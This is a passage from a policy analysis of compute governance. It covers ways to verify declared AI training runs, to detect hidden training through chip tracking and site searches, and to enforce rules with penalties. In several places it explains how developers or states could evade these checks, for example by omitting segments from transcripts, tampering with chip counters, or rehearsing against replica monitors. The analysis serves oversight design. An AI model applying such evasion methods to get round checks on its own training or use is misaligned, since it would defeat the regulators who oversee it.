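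Proving that a developer had not understated the size of its run would be much cheaper. If the developer secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the steps would use data outside its commitment, and seven random checks would expose this with 99% probability. Counting the messages that pass the taps would reveal any extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of such an audit at $15,000 to $25,000. The audit would add little to a checkpoint at a cloud company, where billing records already limit how large the run could have been, but it would be more valuable at a site that the developer owns.

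The paper lists 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for a complete language model, even one with only a million parameters, in the number formats that AI chips use. If this is impossible, the researchers would have to redesign the protocol. The scheme also excludes reinforcement learning, training spread over several data centers, and models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Many frontier models involve at least one of these, so the scheme would not yet cover much of the training that a checkpoint is meant to observe.

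*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for proving how well a finished model performs on a test. The proof does not cover the model's training, which makes it easier to produce. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. Because the developer commits first, it cannot adjust the model to suit the questions. Producing the proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The auditor could check it in less than half a second. These times come from separate measurements of a model's main operations.

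A proof about a committed model could show that the model refuses dangerous requests or scores poorly on a test of hacking skill, but not which data the developer used or how much compute the run took. It also doesn't prove that the model came out of the declared run, so the developer could train a dangerous model and submit a harmless one. The verifier would need something linking the committed model to the run, such as weight snapshots logged by the chips.

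Slow proofs can also help verify inference if the verifier checks only a sample of requests. At 803 seconds per proof, one chip can produce about 108 a day. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips set aside for proofs, out of a fleet of 200,000, could check about 11,000 requests to a 13-billion-parameter model each day. If every proof passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests had broken the rules. This would help catch a developer that trained a second model on chips it had declared for inference.

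### Confidential computing and meters inside chips

Confidential computing uses a sealed area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner cannot read. The chip can also use a secret key, built in by the manufacturer, to sign a report of the software it is running. A developer could use such reports to prove to a regulator, without showing it the code or data, that it had run a particular safety test, had not used a forbidden dataset or had stayed below a compute threshold.

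Nvidia's H100 already has this feature, but Ansari reports that it did not yet support jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Nvidia has suggested that its next generation of chips would add this support. Researchers have repeatedly broken into similar sealed areas on Intel processors, sometimes by manipulating the chip's voltage. Nvidia designed the H100's version to keep cloud customers' data private, and it does not protect the processor from someone who can physically attack it. The verifier also has to trust the company that made the keys, and China might find it hard to trust an American company.

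On-chip metering has a narrower purpose, since a basic meter only counts operations. Adapting the H100's existing counters would be the cheapest option, but Nvidia built them to find faults, and an operator who controls the firmware could tamper with them.

Another proposal is to scatter thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each circuit would deduct completed work from an allowance, and if the allowance ran out before an authority issued a new license, part of the chip would stop working. Ten thousand of these circuits, with up to 40,000 transistors each, would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari considers this transistor budget tight once designers add defenses against attackers who measure or disturb the chip's power supply.

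The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would place the AI chip and a second "guarantee" processor in a sealed enclosure. The second processor would see all the instructions and data going in and out of the chip, so it could verify the size of a run by counting operations, and its content by recording hashes of the training data and showing that certain computations had not taken place. Opening the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is possible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Nobody has published a figure for how much it would slow the chip down.

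Ansari rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development, or speculative. Physical inspections and cloud companies' records are rated currently deployable. On-chip metering, FlexHEG, proof of training and confidential computing for AI workloads are rated as requiring research and development, meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. Liu and Sharma published their system five months after Ansari's April 2026 ratings, so proof of training now has a prototype, at least for small models and trainers who do not attack the recording software.

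Hardware will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that the mechanisms would take another four years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies had started in April 2026, the mechanisms would come into wide use sometime between late 2031 and 2034. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow six to ten years for custom verification chips.

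Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof. A state laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but doing the same to thousands would be slow and likely to leave traces inspectors could find. Sabotage during design or manufacture is a greater danger, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### Choosing a method

A domestic regulator can demand records and punish anyone who falsifies them, so it has a simpler option than most of these methods. It can send an auditor, bound by confidentiality, to re-execute parts of the developer's transcript. For metering, Ansari suggests adapting existing counters where operators cooperate and reserving sealed designs such as FlexHEG for international verification. The methods that rival states would need are the least developed. The last two columns of the table are judgments based on the evidence above.

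| Method | Readiness in December 2026 | Domestic oversight | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution of transcript segments | Working system for models up to 2 billion parameters; chip logging not built | Best available option, with a trusted auditor | Needs independent evidence, such as taps or chip logs, and a cluster both sides trust |
| Network taps and sealed re-execution | Design, with some parts prototyped | More elaborate than most regulators need | Most promising option for existing chips, but harder for training than for inference |
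| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Blueprint; no training run proved | Unnecessary if an auditor can see the data | Attractive if it works, but still needs taps |
| Zero-knowledge proof about a finished model | Main operations measured up to 13 billion parameters | Useful for confidential test results | Useful only with proof that this is the model the developer trained |
| Confidential computing | On sale, but not ready to verify whole training runs | Good for specific claims, such as having run a safety test | Weak, because one side must trust the other's chip companies |
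| Existing counters on chips | Built into chips such as the H100 | Useful where the operator cooperates | Too easy to alter |
| FlexHEG | Needs research; likely to take until the 2030s | Possible later, but probably excessive | Strong in principle, if both sides can trust how the chips are made |

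## Finding training that avoids registered facilities

Re-executing a declared run cannot reveal an undeclared one. To find an undeclared run, an authority has to look for computing that is missing from its records, inside data centers it knows about or elsewhere. Training could avoid a compute checkpoint in five broad ways.

| How training could avoid the checkpoint | What would reveal it | Remaining gap |
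|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training at a registered site | Chip-hours the operator cannot account for | Small if inspectors can re-run work, larger if they have only meter readings |
| One run spread over several cloud companies | Combined customer records | Small within one country, large across borders |
| A hidden or foreign site | Sales records, power use, satellite images, insiders | Small above about 10 megawatts unless someone conceals the site, large below that |
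| Diverted chips | Serial numbers, customs data, location checks | Probably hundreds of thousands of chips |
| Training over many distant sites | Chip records, network traffic, insiders | About a thousandth of frontier scale so far |

Detecting a run split among cloud companies is mainly a matter of checking records, because each company still bills for its share. An authority can demand those bills at home but not abroad. Fortune (2025) relayed a report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives of data to train models on Nvidia chips there. Satellite images could not have shown who was using the data center, and only its operator or the Malaysian government could have identified them.

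### Spare capacity at a registered site

A covered run could use only a small part of the capacity of today's largest data centers. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, cites an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 operations for GPT-4. Based on these figures, a run of 10^26 operations would use about 7% of the Atlanta site's capacity over three months.

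The operator has to account for at least 93% of its chip-hours to rule out such a run. It lists every job, and the verifier re-runs a random sample. If 7% of the listed chip-hours were false, checking 42 chip-hours at random would expose at least one false one with 95% probability, assuming every false entry fails the check. The verifier also needs to know how long each job should take, because an entry that overstates a job's length leaves chip-hours free for something else. Baker and colleagues list estimating job lengths as an open research problem.

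A site that mostly runs inference could instead limit the links between groups of 128 chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, to make joint training impractical. They think operators could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need physical access to the site but would not have to see any code.

At 34% utilization, a group of 128 H100s would perform about 3.3 × 10^23 operations in 90 days, a thirtieth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. No group could cross the threshold alone, so the bandwidth limit only has to stop groups from working together. A group generating 100,000 tokens of text a second, at four bytes a token, would need 3.2 megabits a second, which a 10-megabit-per-second link could carry. Sending a full update for a 500-billion-parameter model, about a terabyte, over the same link would take more than nine days.

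Better compression is weakening this protection. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model trained over the internet with updates compressed more than 146-fold. At that ratio, the terabyte would take about an hour and a half to send. An authority would have to set the limit close to what text requires, and even then it might only slow joint training. Images and video need faster links, so a limit that strict would also hinder some lawful services.

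### Searching without access

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts its ten methods into three classes. Governments can use five of them without the suspected country's permission, three require access to its buildings, and two depend on features built into chips.

Sales records are probably the best place to start, because the seller keeps them and the buyer cannot alter them. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would rely mainly on several years of records from chip makers, server makers and distributors. Even a classified government project has probably bought its chips through a traceable channel. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because few companies make chips and partly because many small sites may be able to train a model together.

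Customs data can show that chips are missing, but not where they are. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Financial and corporate records can be more specific. In *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, Zhao, Wee and colleagues used company filings, many registered with China's central bank, to trace nearly 400 servers to companies in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui. But public documents show only a fraction of the trade. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched six months of Chinese procurement records and found universities and research institutes buying just 56 restricted chips. It also found 50 diverted shipments in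 trade data from 2023 to 2025, and warned that its findings "almost certainly understate" the total.

Outsiders can sometimes detect chips over a network. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* describes how an Israeli security firm identified 32 banned chips through the software that operators use to monitor them. The firm could not tell which building the chips were in.

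Analysts look for cooling equipment to find the building itself. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square meters. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

The only published error rates for this search appear to come from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. It found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size, Koopmanschap and Barten report. Four misses are very little evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a cutoff near 10 megawatts fits what is known about cooling. A site just below that size could complete a training run covered by California's law, but slowly. With 10,000 H100s at 34%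 utilization, it would need almost a year to perform 10^26 operations in 16-bit format, or about half that in 8-bit.

Electricity records become less useful at about the same size. Unlike most commercial buildings, data centers draw steady power day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, and a count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, which use power similarly. Governments could check a list of that length. But there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, hidden among millions of ordinary customers with similar demand. According to the draft treaty, electricity data is usually less sensitive than other intelligence, so governments could share it more easily.

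These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the upper end would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly concludes that putting 100,000 H100s' worth of computing on the seabed is feasible only under demanding conditions and would probably be detectable during construction or maintenance.

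A hidden site also needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who exposed Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and intelligence work more dependable than satellite images, which they treat as a supplement. But nobody knows how often these methods would succeed. A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the site and how loyal they are. A government may also be unable to show other countries the intelligence behind an accusation.

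### Inspecting sites and counting chips

Inspectors with access to a data center can compare the serial numbers of its chips with the operator's declared inventory. Such a count can reveal a shortfall, as with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI puts the missing chips' computing power at about 111,000 H100s, nearly three times what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs in 90 days. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and a shortfall doesn't show where the chips went.

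Serial numbers can also show where a chip left its authorized route, but only after someone finds the chip. On November 30, 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte said it had used them to trace servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte had shipped the servers about a year earlier, in late 2025, which left enough time for several 90-day training runs.

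Inspections work only if the inspectors are independent. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that suppliers often leave inspections to local sales staff, who have a reason to keep the customer. Prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived some inspectors and had help from others. A checkpoint should use inspectors who don't work for the seller, and they should arrive at short notice, as inspectors can under the treaty banning chemical weapons. Nuclear inspectors also use numbered seals that show whether anyone has moved or opened an item between visits.

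Inspectors could also visit chip factories, where the number of lithography machines limits how many chips a site can produce. This would make it much harder to hide new chips, but it would do nothing about chips that companies have already sold.

### Chips that report their location

A chip can help prove where it is by answering a signed message from a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometers. A server in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that a chip was not in Shanghai, more than 3,500 kilometers away. The method depends on keeping the chip's signing key secret, and Scher and Thiergart expect it would need better chip security than exists today.

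The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check. The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a disagreement over whether companies can comply with the bill's requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them untested and potentially unworkable. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this. In September, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research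 group, judged signals from the chip the cheapest of the bill's options.

The act may turn out weaker than a signal-based system. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a self-described non-expert, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March. That text gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and counts "periodic" audits as a sufficient mechanism, without requiring them to be random. It also covers only chips abroad, so a domestic checkpoint would need its own rule for chips sold at home. Locating a chip would not disable it, but Foster plans a separate bill next year requiring advanced chips to verify a license before they could operate.

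Chips might also report forbidden uses. Nvidia once sold graphics cards that detected when their owners were mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* treats these cards as the nearest precedent. Neither kind of reporting would cover older chips unless their owners could add it later.

### How many chips are unaccounted for

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents of computing power had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

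Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first drew on indictments and news reports, which together allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted from legitimate supply chains. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases gave a median of about 530,000. Epoch AI also multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000.

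The weakest step is the adjustment for undetected cases, because nobody has measured what share of chip diversion is detected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had noticed about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

Nvidia disputes that smuggling matters. It told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket". But court cases exclude smuggling that nobody has detected or prosecuted. By Epoch AI's figures, the publicly alleged cases alone account for a little over 1% of the world's computing power.

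Koopmanschap and Barten instead ask how many chips have a known owner. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to a particular company. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Some of that million are probably also in the smuggling estimate, so the two figures should not be added together.

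### Training over distant sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several frontier models have already been trained across more than one of their developer's data centers. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a much larger run, using 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but expects developers to build bigger single sites first. Registration would still cover such a run because every site would be large enough to register, and the authority would only have to add up the computation done at each one.

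Training over ordinary internet connections is a bigger problem, because every site involved could be too small to require registration. *Covenant-72B* describes its run as the largest of this kind. It trained a model with 72 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took roughly 4.8 × 10^23 operations. That is about 0.1% of the compute used for Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run of any kind, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Astral Codex Ten gives the same percentage. The gap is larger if newer models have used more compute than Grok 4.

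Pluralis Research, a company that develops these methods, reported a later run in *Agora* (2026). Over 40 days, 330 contributors trained a model, mostly on consumer graphics chips that could join and leave the run at any time. The system was 63% as efficient as a conventional group of H100s. The reported speeds imply that the contributors' chips had a combined peak speed equal to only about 41 H100s.

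Efficiency falls as the number of sites grows. According to Jaime Sevilla's review of the field for Epoch AI, *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting the training compute by a third. A simple extrapolation suggests that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data center. In Rahman's simulations, a 10^25 run over slow links costs about three times as much as a centralized one, and costs rise sharply for larger runs.

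These penalties would deter a company looking for the cheapest way to train, but perhaps not a government that wanted to avoid inspection. The penalties may also shrink. Internet-based runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs, and would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts they will catch up this decade, because the projects would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, which is well below today's frontier but twice the EU's threshold.

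Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the machines only generate attempts at tasks. One such run in 2025, INTELLECT-2, used more than 800 machines.

An authority could easily find a public project, because such projects recruit contributors openly, but it would have trouble inspecting hundreds of participants. It would have to find a secret network through the network's chip purchases, its staff or the regular traffic between its sites. Rahman recommends tracking chips, encouraging whistleblowers and setting registration thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because small sites often lack the memory to train a large model efficiently.

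### How much hidden capacity would defeat the rule

The table shows how small a hidden site could be at different thresholds, assuming 90 days of training on H100s at 34% utilization in 16-bit format and about 1 megawatt per 1,000 chips.

| Size of hidden run (operations) | H100s needed | Power | Share of 20.2 million chips | Could satellites find a single site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 380 | 0.4 MW | 0.002% | Very unlikely |
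| 10^25 | 3,800 | 4 MW | 0.02% | Doubtful |
| 10^26 | 38,000 | 38 MW | 0.2% | Probably, unless concealed |
| 10^27 | 380,000 | 380 MW | 1.9% | Very likely |

A domestic rule set at 10^26 could probably work despite these gaps. To evade it, a company would have to buy about $1.5 billion worth of H100s, connect them to the grid and keep its staff quiet, all in a country where officials can subpoena its suppliers. If it then sold the model, it would have to explain where it had trained the model. Training in a foreign data center would be much easier, and is the rule's main weakness. At 10^24, the chips would cost only about $15 million, and enforcement would depend on sales records and insiders.

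A treaty is easier to evade because a government hiding a site also controls the power company, the customs office and the police. The estimated one million unaccounted-for chips could supply 26 sites of 38,000 chips each, if they were as fast as H100s and someone gathered them. Neither the United States nor China can therefore be sure from existing records that the other has no hidden site capable of a 10^26 run.

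Beijing may still know about smuggled chips. Selling them is legal in China, and China could declare them under a treaty. But the United States would have no complete sales record to check the declaration against.

How much a hidden site matters also depends on what the treaty allows. If both countries could openly train models with 10^27 operations, a secret run of 10^26 would give little advantage. The draft treaty would prohibit training above 10^24 operations and require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Under those rules, a secret 10^26 run would be 100 times larger than anything the other side could lawfully train. A run just over the limit would need only a few hundred chips, far too few for satellites or power records to reveal.

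If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, the stock of hidden chips can only shrink as old ones fail. But better algorithms could let the remaining hidden chips train more capable models over time.

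## Enforcement and its costs

Suppose a customer renting 30,000 chips has declared the job as inference, and on day 20 the cloud company's classifier flags it as training. Most such alarms are false, so the company should first ask the customer about the job. Closing the account is a much later step, and a fine or prosecution comes later still.

### From a flag to a penalty

Heim and colleagues suggest that compute providers ask customers to explain unusual jobs, as a bank might ask a client about an odd transfer. The customer might show that it had trained several small models, none large enough for the rule to cover. Or it might say that it was processing millions of documents overnight, which the provider can partly check against its network records.

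If the explanation doesn't fit, the provider can search its own records, but a regulator or an independent auditor should examine the code and data, because those belong to the customer. Regulators may not have the staff for this. The US government's counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

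If the job is a covered training run, it would complete nearly a quarter of its training during a three-week investigation. The provider could therefore slow or pause the job until the investigation ends. A pause does little lasting harm to a training run, because the developer can resume from the latest weight snapshot. If the customer is running an inference service, as it declared, a pause would do much more harm because users would lose access at once. Cutting the job to 15,000 chips instead would halve the speed of a hidden training run but might let a genuine inference service keep running, though slowly.

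Pauses are also expensive. By the earlier estimate, 30,000 idle H100s lose about $820,000 in value a day. If the provider responded to nine false alarms a year with a ten-day pause each time, the pauses would cost about $74 million and catch at most two hidden runs. A letter costs almost nothing, so there is a practical case for graduated sanctions, which start mild and become harsher as the evidence and the seriousness of the breach grow.

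| Step | Who acts | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Provider | Providers can already ask |
| Closer inspection | Provider for usage records; regulator or auditor for code and data | The EU can evaluate models, but no authority appears to have a general power to inspect training runs |
| Slower or paused access | Provider, with a regulator's order for a long pause | Technically easy, but no law requires it for an undeclared run |
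| Refusal or closed account | Provider, alone or on a regulator's order | Common for breaches of contract; US officials can also prohibit certain foreign accounts |
| Fine | Regulator, with appeal to a court | Only for breaches of existing laws, such as those on AI models and exports |
| Prosecution | Prosecutor and criminal court | Only for existing crimes |
| Finding against a state | Treaty body | Proposed |

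Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that authorities halt frontier training runs they were not notified about. They could then sanction both the developer and the data center, depending on how much each was to blame. The data center needs its own penalty because it loses revenue by enforcing the rule. If chips rent for $2 an hour, the hypothetical run earns the provider $1.4 million a day, which gives it a strong incentive to accept a weak excuse from the developer.

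Prosecutors usually have to prove that someone broke the rule knowingly, and their case could also be affected by who received the developer's declaration. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, but a false statement to a cloud provider is harder to prosecute. The developer should therefore send its declaration to the authority, even if the provider also gets a copy.

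### Stopping an account and stopping a model

Providers control their hardware physically and through software, and already revoke customers' access when they need to. Heim and colleagues rate this account-level enforcement as highly feasible. Providers cannot currently enforce at the model level, by refusing service wherever a particular model is running, unless they can see the customer's code or data.

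Suppose an authority bans a finished model and the provider closes the developer's account. A week later, another customer loads a copy of the same weights. The provider can see that its chips are doing inference but cannot tell which model they are running. Confidential computing might eventually let the chips report a hash of the weights, but changing a single weight would change the hash. Customers could therefore easily evade a list of banned models, so the rule would have to allow only approved models.

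A compute checkpoint mostly avoids this problem because it applies before there is a finished model to copy. Closing the account on day 20 leaves the developer with a model that has completed less than a quarter of its planned training. But the developer may have downloaded a snapshot and could continue training it elsewhere, so the authority should also alert other providers.

Heim and colleagues also want to keep verification separate from enforcement. Police or intelligence agencies may know something about a customer that isn't in the provider's data, and the provider may find a breach that calls for a fine instead of a shutdown. In both cases, it makes sense for a regulator to choose the penalty.

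### When cheating pays

Cankaya borrows a test for deterrence from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who studied opponents that will cheat only if they expect to stay hidden. Such an opponent has no reason to cheat when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from cheating

Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by cheating, because it could release its model three months early. It plans to train on forbidden data for ten days and leave those days out of its transcript. In the earlier example, with the run divided into 1,000 segments, 59 random checks had about a 6% chance of finding the one false segment. To deter the developer, the penalty would have to exceed $200 million ÷ 0.06, or about $3.3 billion. With 10,000 segments, the same 59 checks would have only about a 0.6% chance, and the penalty would have to be roughly ten times as large. If billing records and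 chip logs raised the chance of detection to 95%, a penalty of $211 million would be enough.

These figures assume that a developer who is caught keeps the $200 million. If the authority can also take away the gain, for example by making the developer delete the model, the penalty can be smaller.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
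|---|---|---|
| 6% | $3.3 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 50% | $400 million | $200 million |
| 95% | $211 million | $11 million |

Ordering developers to delete models trained in violation of the rule helps a lot if violations are likely to be detected, but hardly at all if detection is rare. In a 2021 precedent, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo-app company Everalbum delete algorithms it had developed with users' photos. But a regulator would struggle to prove that no copy of a model's weights remained.

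Existing fines vary widely by this test. The EU's maximum of 3% of global turnover comes to $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, which would deter the $200 million violation if the chance of detection were above one in three. California's SB 53 caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation. That fine would not deter the violation even if detection were certain, although a large company would also risk its reputation and its government contracts. Neither law penalizes bypassing a checkpoint, so a new rule would need its own scale of fines.

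Repeated cheating is riskier. A developer that cheated ten times, with an independent 6% risk of getting caught each time, would have a 46% chance of getting caught at least once. Cankaya sees this as a major advantage for the verifier, because a cheater has to stay hidden every time. But Cankaya points out that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment. A method that works once may then keep working, and the risks would no longer be independent.

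Penalties seem much less likely to deter states. A government that expects a secret model to give it a decisive military advantage may value that advantage so highly that no realistic penalty outweighs it. The penalties are also uncertain, because they depend on what other governments are willing to do years later. A treaty therefore has to rely more on detecting a run early, before the cheating state has anything useful.

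### A fault or a breach?

A verifier can't tell from a failed check alone what caused it. Cankaya gives the example of a hash that doesn't match because the operator may have cheated, a cosmic ray may have flipped a bit, or the checking software may have malfunctioned. Operators have less to fear from detection if they can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya cites the overconfident intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

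Silent hardware errors could cause an honest developer to fail checks in almost every inspection of a large run. If the imagined run were divided into 10,000 segments, 6% to 48% of them would contain such an error at the rates given earlier. A verifier that re-executed 59 segments and required an exact match would expect about 4 to 28 failures from an honest developer.

Cankaya therefore wants tests, before a system goes into use, to establish how often honest sites fail and why, along with an agreed procedure for increasing disclosure and investigation step by step until the parties can attribute a failure to error or malice. Cankaya leaves the procedure itself open and asks readers for suggestions.

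In one possible procedure, the verifier would first repeat the failed check on different machines to rule out a fault in its own equipment. The operator would then hand over the error logs for the chips that did the work, and the verifier would test those chips. The verifier could also compare the number of failures with the normal rate. If honest runs fail an average of 3.5 checks out of 59, twelve failures would happen by chance in fewer than one in a thousand honest runs. Inspectors would then have good grounds to see the underlying data and interview staff. The procedure also needs a deadline, after which a failure the operator won't help explain counts as a breach. Otherwise, a cheater could stall until training finished.

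Counting failures catches only widespread cheating. A developer that hid ten days of forbidden training behind one false segment would add one failure to the three or four expected anyway. To catch it, the verifier would have to measure the size of each mismatch, since ten days of extra training should change the weights far more than one wrong number would.

### What the US government did in June 2026

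The US government showed in June 2026 that it could act against a frontier developer within hours, although it restricted finished models rather than compute.

On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing for the development or release of new models, so officials could not use it to make a developer ask permission for a training run.

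Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a different power and sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs an export license for a particular item. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a license before any foreign person, even an Anthropic employee, could have access to the company's Mythos and Fable models. The law firm calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

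Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic disabled both models, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* recounts. An AI company cannot quickly establish every user's nationality.

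Three days after the letter, senior technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials to negotiate. The department withdrew the controls on June 30. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Global access to Fable 5 returned on July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

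The government took the harshest step first and negotiated afterward, which is nearly the reverse of graduated sanctions. This was effective because the government went to the developer, which could switch off its own models, rather than to the cloud companies, which could not have identified them. The ban on access for foreign employees came closest to controlling training, since it could have kept many engineers from working on the models. But officials learned nothing through the letter about how Anthropic had trained the models or what it would train next.

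The government returned to voluntary measures in the fall. On September 29, Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that calls for monitoring models during training and for outside audits of the companies' controls. The accord creates no legal duties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

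### Resident inspectors

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to inspection in the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Every frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, similar to an employee's, to examine its finished models and how it trained them. In October, Anthropic gave this access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

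NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

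According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order changes and impose penalties, and the bank can't remove the examiner. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, and it can publish a warning about a training run but has no power to stop one.

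Even so, this is the best existing model for observing a developer that owns its data centers. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, so it avoids a conflict of interest common among private auditors. A law could turn the arrangement into enforcement by making access compulsory and requiring inspectors to report suspected breaches to a regulator.

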